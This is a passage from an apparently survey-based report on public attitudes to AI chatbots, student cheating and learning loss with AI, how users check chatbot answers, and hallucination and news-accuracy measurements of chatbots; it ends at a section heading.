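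Some of the gap between the harm people see in others' lives and the harm they see in their own may be a mistake. People tend to think that a medium influences or harms others more than it does them, which researchers call the third-person effect. They also know their own lives directly but know society largely through the news, which reports chatbots' worst failures and seldom their ordinary successes. If half the public expects AI to damage people's relationships and hardly anyone sees damage to their own, either the public is too pessimistic about others or users overlook harm to themselves. Opinion surveys can't show which is true, because they record only what people believe in both cases.

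The same caution applies to the most favourable results for chatbots. In the February survey, 28% of adults said chatbots make them better informed and 5% said chatbots make them less informed. Among users alone, the figures are about 57% and 10%. But a user who believes a hallucination will count it as something learned, so the 28% may include people who were misled without noticing.

### Why use and disapproval can rise together

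Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%, while concern about AI did not change. In Britain, chatbot use also grew as opinion became more negative. These totals alone don't prove that millions of people use a product they disapprove of. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 40% expect AI to harm society, the two groups could in principle have no overlap.

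Some adults under 30 use chatbots and also expect AI to harm society. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that 66% of this age group use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of young adults are in both groups, and the true figure is probably much higher. Kennedy and colleagues provide more direct evidence for adults of all ages. Among people who say they interact with AI several times a day or more, 42% are more concerned than excited and only 16% are more excited than concerned.

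Individual users are nevertheless less worried than non-users. Among people who interact with AI less often than several times a week, 62% are mainly concerned about it. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* reports a similar divide in Britain, where more than half of people with no direct experience of AI regard it as a risk, compared with a quarter of regular users. The surveys do not establish whether using AI makes people less worried or whether people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

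Even if using AI makes people less worried, the effect has been too small to offset whatever is increasing concern. The share of Americans who interact with AI several times a day or more grew from 27% in December 2022 to 31% in June 2025, and the share who seldom interact with it fell from 44% to 38%. If each group had been as worried in 2022 as it was in 2025, this shift would have lowered overall concern by about one point. Concern rose by 12 points, so people with similar habits must have become more worried.

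People can reasonably use a chatbot they distrust. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. A user who checks the answers can find a chatbot useful even if they don't consider it reliable. Some use is also not a free choice. An employee may have to use the chatbot the company has bought, and a student may feel at a disadvantage without one if the rest of the class has it. In the King's survey, 70% of UK adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

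### Younger adults, and people who limit their own use

Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans and expect more harm. Chatbot use falls from 66% among adults under 30 to 23% among those aged 65 and over, and the share expecting a negative effect on society falls from 48% to 35%. Part of the second gap reflects uncertainty, since 21% of the oldest group are not sure, compared with 8% of the youngest. In the October poll that ABC News reports, which offered fewer ways to abstain, people under 30 were still more negative, with 65% calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

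Heavy chatbot use does not seem to explain why adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to expect harm to society. Adults aged 30 to 49 use chatbots nearly as much (61%), and slightly more of them use one daily, yet they are about as likely to expect harm (39%) as people over 50. Worry about work is a more plausible explanation. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 39% to 55%. People starting their careers have the most to lose from a bad job market, but the parallel rise does not show that worry about jobs caused the broader concern.

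Worry about AI is less concentrated among the young than headlines about anxious youth suggest. On Pew's question about concern and excitement, the over-65s are still at least as worried as the under-30s, at 59%. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found no difference between age groups in the share who see more risks than benefits. But 47% of Britons aged 16 to 29 think AI will benefit them personally, compared with 16% of those aged 70 and over.

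In the King's survey, 42% of UK adults said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, including some who are positive about it. The most common reason they chose was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working as they do now (22%). Generation Z, the youngest adults in the survey, were more likely than millennials or baby boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. Kate Devlin, one of the researchers, concludes that the public is not split into supporters and opponents, because many people "hold both opinions at once."

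Someone who keeps confidential documents away from ChatGPT, or who likes to write their own letters, has solved the problem for themselves and may not want to restrict anyone else's use. Limiting one's own use does not protect against other people's fakes, however, so someone who mainly fears fakes has more reason to want a rule.

### Open questions and lists

When the Office for National Statistics asked how AI could negatively affect people's lives, 81% said it could make it difficult to tell whether news or information is fake. The use of personal data without consent came second with 77%, and a greater chance of cybercrime third with 63%. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 18% of the high-risk group, or 10% of all adults, wrote about damage to accurate information. Most of this difference between Britons and Americans probably comes from how the researchers asked.

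The British respondents could select as many items as they liked from a list, while Pew asked the American respondents to write their main reason in their own words. Pew also left out the quarter of the sample who had rated the risks as medium, some of whom would surely have ticked "fake news" if they had seen it on a list. Finally, the British question was about the respondent's own life and the American one about society.

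After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center showed how listing possible answers affects survey responses. It asked some voters to name the issue that had mattered most to their vote, and read others a list of five issues. The economy was the choice of 58% of voters who heard the list, while 35% of those who didn't hear it named the economy and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list.

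A list reminds people of harms they would not have thought of, and ticking a box takes little effort. The 81% accepted that fakes could affect them once the possibility was mentioned, while the 10% named false information as a main danger without being prompted. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what makes someone want a restriction, though it leaves out people who worry strongly about false information but happened to write about a different concern.

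A survey's list of harms also limits which ones can rank highest. When people rated the risk of various consequences in the October poll reported by ABC News, hacking of secure computer systems came top, with 73% calling it a high risk, ahead of job losses (65%) and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%). In the open answers of 2025, malicious uses had ranked well below lost skills. The wording of the scale matters as well. In the same October poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while Quinnipiac found in September that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks this outcome is unlikely but dreadful could be concerned about it without rating the risk as high.

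Rankings differ again when people judge concrete situations. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) recruited 960 Americans online in August and September 2025 and showed each of them one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, a cook asks Waso for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy. In another, a high school student has to write an essay without help. Half the participants read only how someone was using Waso and then described what could go wrong. The other half also read about the failure, such as a recipe containing nuts, and judged how likely it was.

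Of the answers about what could go wrong, 27% described hallucinations and 28% other poor output, such as robotic prose. Participants rarely mentioned problems that arise before a chatbot reaches the user, such as how its developer collects data. Li and colleagues infer that people notice the failures they have seen in a chatbot's answers. This is consistent with 93% of the participants using generative AI tools, which also means that they don't represent the public. Most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which steered people towards describing bad chatbot answers rather than deliberate misuse. The study is better evidence that users know about hallucinations than that they rank them above other harms.

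### Education compared with other uses

Biały and colleagues observe that people tend to support AI where it seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to resist it where it seems to replace human judgement. Quinnipiac's March poll shows a similar contrast between health care and education. Americans were almost evenly divided on health care, with 45% expecting AI to do more harm than good and 43% more good than harm. On education, 64% expected more harm and 27% more good. The education figures had been 54% and 32% a year earlier, so opinion had worsened by more than sampling error could explain.

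Unfamiliarity does not explain this pessimism. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 67% expected it to do more harm than good in education, compared with 61% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Generation Z, the generation closest to school age, was among the most negative, with 68% expecting more harm. In the oldest generation, 47% expected more harm, but another 30% had no opinion.

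Respondents were not asked what kind of harm they had in mind, so the 64% may include people worried about cheating, lost learning, teachers' jobs or pupils' privacy. Measuring each worry would require separate questions, such as the one on cheating that Pew Research Center has asked teenagers.

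## Cheating: what people believe and what students report

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted from 25 September to 9 October 2025. Ipsos reached the teenagers through parents on its randomly recruited panel. Pew asked how often, "as far as you know", students at the teenager's school use chatbots "to cheat on their schoolwork". Of all teenagers surveyed, 59% said at least somewhat often (13% extremely often, 21% very often and 25% somewhat often), 14% said rarely or never, and 15% were not sure. The rest were not asked, because they study at home or had never heard of chatbots. Among those who were asked, 67% said at least somewhat often.

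Press reports have described these answers imprecisely. Prothero (2026), in *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?*, writes that a third of students think such cheating happens "extremely often", but Pew's figure also includes those who said "very often". Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*, leaves out the "extremely often" group and uses "normal" in the headline, though it was not one of Pew's answer options.

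Pew asked teenagers how often cheating happens across their whole school. Even in Pew's exact wording, the result is easy to misread as the share of students who cheat. If ten pupils in a school of 1,000 had ChatGPT write an essay for them every week, they would hand in more than 300 such essays in a school year. A classmate could fairly call that "somewhat often", although 99% of the pupils were honest. Pew also let each teenager decide what counts as cheating.

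The survey questions Pew has published don't include one about whether teenagers themselves cheat, though Pew has held some questions back. Just over half of teenagers (54%) have used chatbots for help with schoolwork, including 48% who have researched a topic with one, 43% who have solved a maths problem and 35% who have edited their own writing. One in ten do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Whether any of this is cheating depends on the school's rules, and 58% of parents would be happy for their teenager to get such help.

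Among teenagers who have used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% think that cheating happens regularly at their school, which implies about 39% among other teenagers. The users may know more about what their classmates do, or go to schools where chatbots are more common. They may also assume that other people do what they do.

### What students report about themselves

In *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (February 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues asked 4,354 students at six American high schools about their own behaviour. The students answered around the spring of 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The researchers conclude in the abstract that the spread of AI "has not altered the patterns of academic integrity at schools". Several of them had already compared anonymous answers from three high schools before and after November 2022. In *Cheating in the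 age of generative AI* (2024), they reported that cheating had stayed relatively stable overall, although some kinds had changed more than others.

In an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Education, Denise Pope and Victor Lee, two of the team's researchers, explain that they ask students about particular acts, such as copying material word for word or looking up answers during a test, rather than whether they "cheat". This avoids the problem that students define cheating differently. Pope told the school that for years before ChatGPT, between 60% and 70% of students reported at least one such act.

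So many students already cheat in some way that the share who cheat at all can miss changes caused by chatbots. A student who copied a friend's answers in 2022 and ChatGPT's in 2024 counts as one cheat in both years, and so does a student who used to copy one exercise a month and now copies all of them. A stable share is good evidence that ChatGPT had not turned large numbers of honest students into cheats by 2024, but weaker evidence that students cheat no more often than they did.

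The six schools volunteered for the survey, so they may also differ from the rest of the country, perhaps because schools that invite researchers in already take honesty seriously. The data are also old, given how quickly students' use of AI is changing. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) summarises a December 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND of more than 1,200 students, from middle school to college. In that survey, 62% reported using AI for homework help, up from 48% a few months earlier.

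By far the largest count comes from Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues, who analysed answers from more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities and published the results in *Science* in May 2026. Chirikov told Kapoor in an interview for the university that about two thirds of the students used generative AI, and that at least 9% of these users had cheated with it. That is about 6% of all the students. The share who had cheated was 7% among monthly users and 26% among daily users, but the researchers can't tell whether heavy use leads students to cheat or students inclined to cheat use AI more.

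Chirikov's team questioned students indirectly, so that they could admit to cheating without exposing themselves. In one version of this method, each student secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell from a single "yes" whether that student cheated. But if a share *p* of the students have cheated, the share who answer "yes" will be about 1/2 + *p*/2, so a result of 55% would mean that about 10% had cheated. Chirikov calls the figures conservative for two reasons. The survey dates from the spring of 2024, which Chirikov says feels like "a past life already", and indirect questioning can't catch students who don't realise that they broke a rule.

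Other estimates vary with what they count. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a study by Reiter and colleagues (2025), which also used a method meant to encourage honesty and estimated that 16% of university students had used AI in an exam or assignment without disclosing it. Some of those students may not have been required to disclose it. *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating* (Sarat, 2026) gives a higher figure, but it covers cheating in general, which Sarat stresses was a problem long before ChatGPT.

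Universities' disciplinary records don't rely on students' honesty, but they miss cheating that teachers don't notice or report. Denkin (2024), in *On Perception of Prevalence of Cheating and Usage of Generative AI*, compared the number of cheating investigations at Uppsala University in Sweden with the opinions of 32 teachers in its information technology department. Investigations rose between 2004 and 2023 but peaked in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic moved teaching online and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Most of the teachers thought cheating had increased during their careers, though few thought it very common.

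British records suggest that some students have switched from plagiarism to AI. In 2025 the Guardian collected figures from universities and found 5.1 proven cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. Proven cases of ordinary plagiarism fell by about as much, from 19 to 15.2 per 1,000. But AI cheating is harder to prove, because there is no original text to compare with the student's, so the true rise may well be larger.

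### Whether students overestimate one another

Several research teams have asked students about both their own use of AI and their classmates'. Padiyath, Viramontes Vargas and colleagues surveyed 158 students near the end of a programming course at the University of Michigan in autumn 2023 (*Insights from Social Shaping Theory*, 2024). In autumn 2025, the university's Center for Research on Learning and Teaching collected 1,611 responses from students whose instructors had volunteered to pass on its survey (*Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*). The Hechinger Report describes an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. Contractor and Reyes surveyed Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025, and quote results from a survey of Dartmouth College by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon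 (2026).

| Survey | Behaviour | What students say of themselves | What they say of their peers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padiyath and colleagues | Using AI for coursework, from 1 (rarely) to 5 (often) | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| University of Michigan Center for Research on Learning and Teaching | Using AI "always" or "usually" | 20% do | 74% think their peers do |
| The same survey | Following the rules on AI | 78% always or usually do | 80% think their peers do so sometimes at most |
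| The Hechinger Report, on Chicago | Using AI at all | 60% do | 90% think the average student does |
| Contractor and Reyes, on Middlebury | Using AI regularly | 62.0% do | 64.5% of peers do, by the average guess |
| The same paper, on Dartmouth | Having AI explain difficult concepts | 66.4% do so frequently | 72.3% of peers do |
| The same paper, on Dartmouth | Having AI draft essays | 17.0% do | 63.4% of peers do |

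The Chicago figures may be consistent, even though they appear to show a large error. If 60% of students use AI, then the average student uses it, and everyone who said so was right. The Michigan answers about following rules are harder to reconcile. If 78% of students really follow the rules at least usually, then the typical student does too, and the 80% who think otherwise are wrong.

Middlebury is the main case in which students seem to judge their peers correctly, but this depends on how the researchers interpreted "regularly". They asked students what share of their peers "regularly" use AI for schoolwork, and compared the average guess with the share who use it at least a few times a month. The students overestimated their peers' use by a wide margin if "regularly" means weekly, since only about 37% use AI that often, but underestimated it if the word means any use during the semester,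 which 83% report. The researchers also asked about using AI rather than cheating with it, so the results don't show whether students misjudge each other's honesty.

At Dartmouth the gap is small for using AI to explain a concept, which few teachers would mind, and very large for using it to draft an essay. Students could be hiding their own use of AI to draft essays or overestimating other people's. The Chicago researchers suspect that shame makes students hide their use. When they asked another 98 undergraduates about it, some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do the work alone.

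Shame is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. The Michigan programming course allowed students to use ChatGPT if they acknowledged it, and the survey was anonymous, yet students still rated their classmates' use well above their own. People notice the classmate with ChatGPT open on a laptop and overlook the one working without it. Students probably both underreport their own use and overestimate their classmates', in which case the true share of Dartmouth students who have AI draft their essays is somewhere between 17% and 63%, a range wide enough to allow very different views of how common AI cheating is.

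Exaggerated beliefs about how common cheating is can also encourage it. Henslee and Settles, in *Students’ Perceptions of Self and Peers Predict Self-Reports of Cheating*, found that students who thought cheating was common were more likely to report having cheated, although students who cheat may just prefer to believe that others do too. At Dartmouth, 39.9% of students feel they have to use AI on assignments outside class because so many others do. Some of the Michigan programmers told Padiyath and colleagues that they had been afraid to use ChatGPT until they saw classmates using it. American colleges faced a similar problem with binge drinking in the 1990s, and many began to publicise how moderately most students drink.

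Teachers' reports need to be read as carefully as teenagers'. The College Board (2026), which runs the SAT admissions test, surveyed more than 3,000 college teachers, and 74% said that students were using AI to write essays. A teacher with 100 students could truthfully say so after catching two of them, so the figure doesn't show how many students do it.

### Where help ends and cheating begins

In the Michigan programming course, students could ask ChatGPT to explain or debug their code, though the instructors discouraged them from generating complete answers. The university's computer science department treats deriving code from AI-generated solutions as a violation of its honour code. About a fifth of the students in the course were computer science majors, so some must have worked under both sets of rules.

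Rules on AI are often inconsistent or unclear. In the 2025 survey at Michigan, 61% of students had encountered a ban on all use of AI, 18% had encountered permission to use it for everything, and 20% had encountered a policy they could not understand. At Middlebury, where each department or teacher sets the rules, 19% of students find them unclear and only 31% know how to cite AI properly. When rules are unclear, students can cheat without knowing it, as they did before chatbots. In *Student and Teacher Views on Cheating in High School*, a study of cheating in general, about half of 85 high school students said they had cheated unintentionally.

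Clearer rules would prevent accidental cheating, but people also disagree about what the rules should be. Pope reports that students in focus groups ask why they can't get the kind of help from ChatGPT that other students get from a parent or tutor, which nobody considered cheating. It is a fair question, and one answer is that a parent's help is limited, while a chatbot will do the whole assignment for anyone who asks. Most students in the 2024 study thought schools should not allow a chatbot to produce an entire paper, but supported using one to get started or to explain a new idea.

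Uses that fall between acceptable help and cheating are hard to judge. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, an organisation concerned with children and technology, told Prothero about watching his teenage son solve a maths problem with ChatGPT. The chatbot broke the problem into steps, as a good tutor might, but Robb could not tell whether it was giving his son the support he needed or just feeding him the answer. Software makes the boundary even harder to see because, as Chirikov points out, a student who opens a grammar checker may be one click away from having AI rewrite the whole piece.

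Teachers and students disagree somewhat about when using AI is cheating. Contractor and Reyes asked 50 college instructors and 51 undergraduates whether AI works *with* the student or does the work *for* the student in each of ten tasks. Averaged over the tasks, 49% of the students and 40% of the instructors said that it works with the student. But the two groups ranked the tasks in much the same order, which suggests that they share an idea of what makes cheating wrong and differ about how much AI use counts as cheating.

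The measured rate of cheating can be several times higher or lower depending on which uses of AI a researcher counts. Among the Michigan students who use AI for writing, 80% have it proofread their work, 66% have it turn their ideas into an outline, 28% have it write a first draft, and 14% have it produce an entire text. From the same answers, a teacher who objects even to proofreading could count most of these students as cheating, while one who objects only to entire texts could count 14%.

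### From dishonesty to lost learning

Even if a school permitted every use of AI, students who hand in a chatbot's work would gain an advantage over those who do their own, and employers would learn less from the grades. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* describes research by Chirikov on the rise in grades in subjects where AI can do much of the work. Moving all assessment into supervised exams would stop this, but Chirikov objects that an exam can't test skills such as writing a long research paper.

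Many teachers worry more about learning than about fairness. In Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* of 1,057 American college teachers, 95% said generative AI will increase students' overreliance on it, and 90% said it will weaken students' critical thinking. In RAND's survey, 67% of students also thought that using AI for schoolwork harms students' critical thinking, up from 54% ten months earlier. Use of AI grew over the same period.

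The most detailed evidence on AI and learning outside the laboratory comes from a county in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) combined a survey of 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 with 30 months of their homework and exam results. It compared the change in pupils' results from the month they reported starting to use AI with the change among pupils who never started. After six months, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 24% and 18%, though the full effect took about two years to appear.

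About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest pupils without AI and still got high marks, so it looks very much as if AI did it for them. These pupils account for most of the loss in exam performance. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got similar exam results. The researchers therefore attribute the loss to skipped practice rather than to AI use itself. The data don't show what the schools allowed, so the behaviour may not have been cheating.

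The comparison assumes that, without AI, pupils who adopted it would have progressed like those who never did. A pupil who was losing interest in school might both start outsourcing homework and do worse in exams, which would exaggerate the effect of AI. The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. A fall of 20% equals 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average scores, or about half that when measured within a single subject. Even the smaller figure would move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom quarter, and few influences on schooling are that strong. The estimated loss has shrunk from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because pupils and teachers have adapted.

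An American study with a different design offers similar evidence. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes how Sina Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are harder to give to one. Between ChatGPT's launch and late 2025, the time high school students spent on each word problem fell by 31%, while the time they spent on graphing problems barely changed. In supervised college placement tests, the share of word problems that students answered correctly after practising on the platform fell from about 80% to about 60%. Their performance on graphing problems did not fall, so the pandemic or a general decline in maths is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers could not see whether any student used AI, but AI use fits the pattern better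 than any other explanation.

If outsourcing schoolwork to chatbots reduces how much students learn, poorer students may lose the most. In Pew's survey, 20% of teenagers in households earning less than $30,000 said they do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more.

Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when students choose whether to use AI, and their results vary with what the AI does and how students use it. High school students in Turkey who practised maths with a chatbot that would give them the answers did better during practice but 17% worse in the exam. At Middlebury, Reyes and Contractor asked students to learn a new concept and write about it. Students with access to AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching, and they scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test, enough to move an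 average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A week later, the gain remained among students who used AI to support their own work but had faded among those who let it do the work for them.

A chatbot built for teaching can also help. Strömberg and colleagues describe a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with a specialised AI tutor than in an active-learning class. These students were highly motivated, so the result may not carry over to teenagers who mainly want to finish their homework. According to FutureEd, the AI tutors that have raised achievement in experiments ask questions and hold back the answer until the student has worked through the problem. The chatbot in the Turkish trial gave answers on request. The researchers had provided it, so students who used it were not cheating, and a rule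 against cheating would not have prevented their loss.

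## False information: what people fear and what has been measured

The other common complaint, that chatbots spread false information, covers both their own errors and the fakes that people make with them. Errors are much easier to measure, because a researcher can ask a chatbot questions with known answers and count the mistakes. To measure the effect of a fake, a researcher has to find out who saw it, who believed it and whether it changed what they did.

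### How many people expect mistakes

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025. The researchers work for Google, which sells Gemini, and for the research arm of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public information campaigns. The participants were paid members of online panels, so the survey has the usual weaknesses of an opt-in poll, though the sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income.

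Seventy per cent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said it rarely does and 2% said it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers, so many people who don't use chatbots are also aware that they make mistakes. But respondents who were very concerned about generative AI had 4.55 times the odds of unconcerned respondents of saying that it often makes mistakes, and those who found it very useful had about a quarter of the odds of those who found it useless. Some people may have become concerned because they saw mistakes, but others probably guessed the error rate from how they felt about AI.

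About one in five respondents (21%) also said that generative AI often gets facts wrong. More surprisingly, 54% thought it makes typing or grammatical errors at least sometimes, although chatbots seldom misspell a word. Poor spelling in a person's writing is a reasonable sign that the facts may be wrong too, but readers who rely on that sign with a chatbot will miss most of its errors.

People can know that chatbots make mistakes without fearing those mistakes. Kelley and colleagues point out that only 3% of respondents to Pew's 2025 survey gave AI's mistakes, including hallucinations, as their reason for rating its risks to society as very high. The broader theme of damage to accurate information came up in 18% of the answers from people who saw high risks, and 81% of Britons ticked a box about fake news. People who fear false information seem mostly to fear no longer knowing what is real.

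### Who checks the answers

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to say in their own words whether they check what generative AI gives them. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they check rarely or never. Those 669 people make up only 45% of the full sample, since many of the others don't use generative AI at all, so the 75% is not a share of the public.

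A quarter of those who answered compare the chatbot's answers with other sources, usually by running a web search. Some open the chatbot's links, put the same question to a second chatbot or ask an expert. And 11% check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts something they already know. The researchers warn that this habit fails when an error is hard to detect. It also works worst for the people who most need it, those who know little about the subject, because they are less likely to notice an error such as a wrong dose.

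People who don't check gave sensible reasons too. Some use chatbots only for entertainment. Some checked at first and stopped after finding few errors, which is reasonable until they ask about a subject the chatbot handles worse. Others wanted to save time. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

Some people may say they check answers because it reflects well on them, so the true figure may be lower than 75%. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) has similar findings for the AI answers that search engines show above their results. The institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, had YouGov survey about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France,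 Japan, Britain and the United States) in June and July 2025. Among people who had seen such answers, 33% said they always or often click the links, 37% sometimes do, and 28% rarely or never do. These figures don't contradict Kelley's, because people can check an answer without using its links, but they suggest that most users check only occasionally.

One remedy is to warn users. Kelley and colleagues showed participants sample notices and let them highlight phrases they liked or disliked. Participants tended to dislike reminders that AI makes mistakes but to like "Double-check for accuracy!", and the researchers advise companies not to keep repeating general warnings to regular users. The survey did not test whether any of the wordings made people check more, so a popular notice may still have no effect. Google also has an interest in showing fewer reminders that its product can be wrong.

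### How often chatbots guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs one of the largest regular tests of hallucination. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities, each with one short correct answer. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answer. The model can't search the web and is told to answer only if it is confident, on the grounds that no answer is better than a wrong one.

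A second model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. The company's main measure of guessing, which it calls the hallucination rate, is

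incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Out of 100 questions, it would give about 5 wrong answers and leave 37 unanswered or only partly answered. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions.

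| Model, October 2026 | Right, out of 100 | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% | 21% |

Claude gives nearly four correct answers for each wrong one, even on questions written to make it fail, so the 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. It also answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model. A user who checks every answer might prefer Claude for its extra correct answers, but Argon would be safer for someone who checks nothing, because it leaves half the questions without a full answer and is seldom wrong about the rest.

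Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, higher than that of any of these three models. If that model got 65 questions in 100 right, it would get about 21 wrong.

Differences this large between models of similar ability suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them. Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who blame the usual way of testing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The same guess would then score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average,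 and guessing would raise the average score only when the model is more likely than not to be right.

Models have improved a great deal on this test, though not steadily. In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8. At that time, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and answered 39% of questions correctly, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 on a revised version of the test, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its hallucination rate from 92% to 51% between two successive models. On the revised questions, the newer of those models had a rate of 50%, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59%.

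The test doesn't show how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use. Most people ask easier questions, and many products now look up the answer on the web, both of which should reduce errors. But few users tell a chatbot to answer only when it is confident. The 70% of Americans who think generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes are right on any reading of these results, but "sometimes" is too vague to show whether they expect too many mistakes or too few.

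### Mistakes about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, has tested chatbots on questions more like the ones people ask. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the EBU produced with the BBC, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity about current affairs. They judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

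The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common kind was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading reference, which affected 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%, according to the press release reproduced in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. One answer in five is a poor record for a news service, but it is less than half the 45% that readers might mistake for the rate of false answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

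Broadcasters have a stake in these findings. Chatbots compete with them for audiences and use their reporting, sometimes without permission, and the EBU and BBC argue in their report that publishers need more control over this use. The journalists also knew they were assessing a rival. But they judged the answers against written criteria, and the chatbots did somewhat better in the BBC's results than in its first test, published in February 2025. One would not expect that improvement if the journalists were determined to find fault.

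The larger difficulty is that the EBU's 2025 figures are old, and several generations of models have appeared since the journalists collected their answers. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU (2025)), but in July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 figures at a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Gemini's low hallucination rate in the later Artificial Analysis test is encouraging, but that test covers facts a model has memorised, while most of Gemini's failures in 2025 involved handling sources.

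More people now use chatbots for news. The same article cites the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences, in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. In Britain, a survey by the communications regulator Ofcom put the figure at about one adult in five (Ponsford (2026), *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Zhang (2026), reporting on the survey for the Xinhua news agency in *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻*, gives the figure as 21% and explains that it covers any use in the past month, so it may include people who asked ChatGPT about one story. The BBC still reached 80% of adults over the same period.

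### Trust in chatbots and in AI-made news

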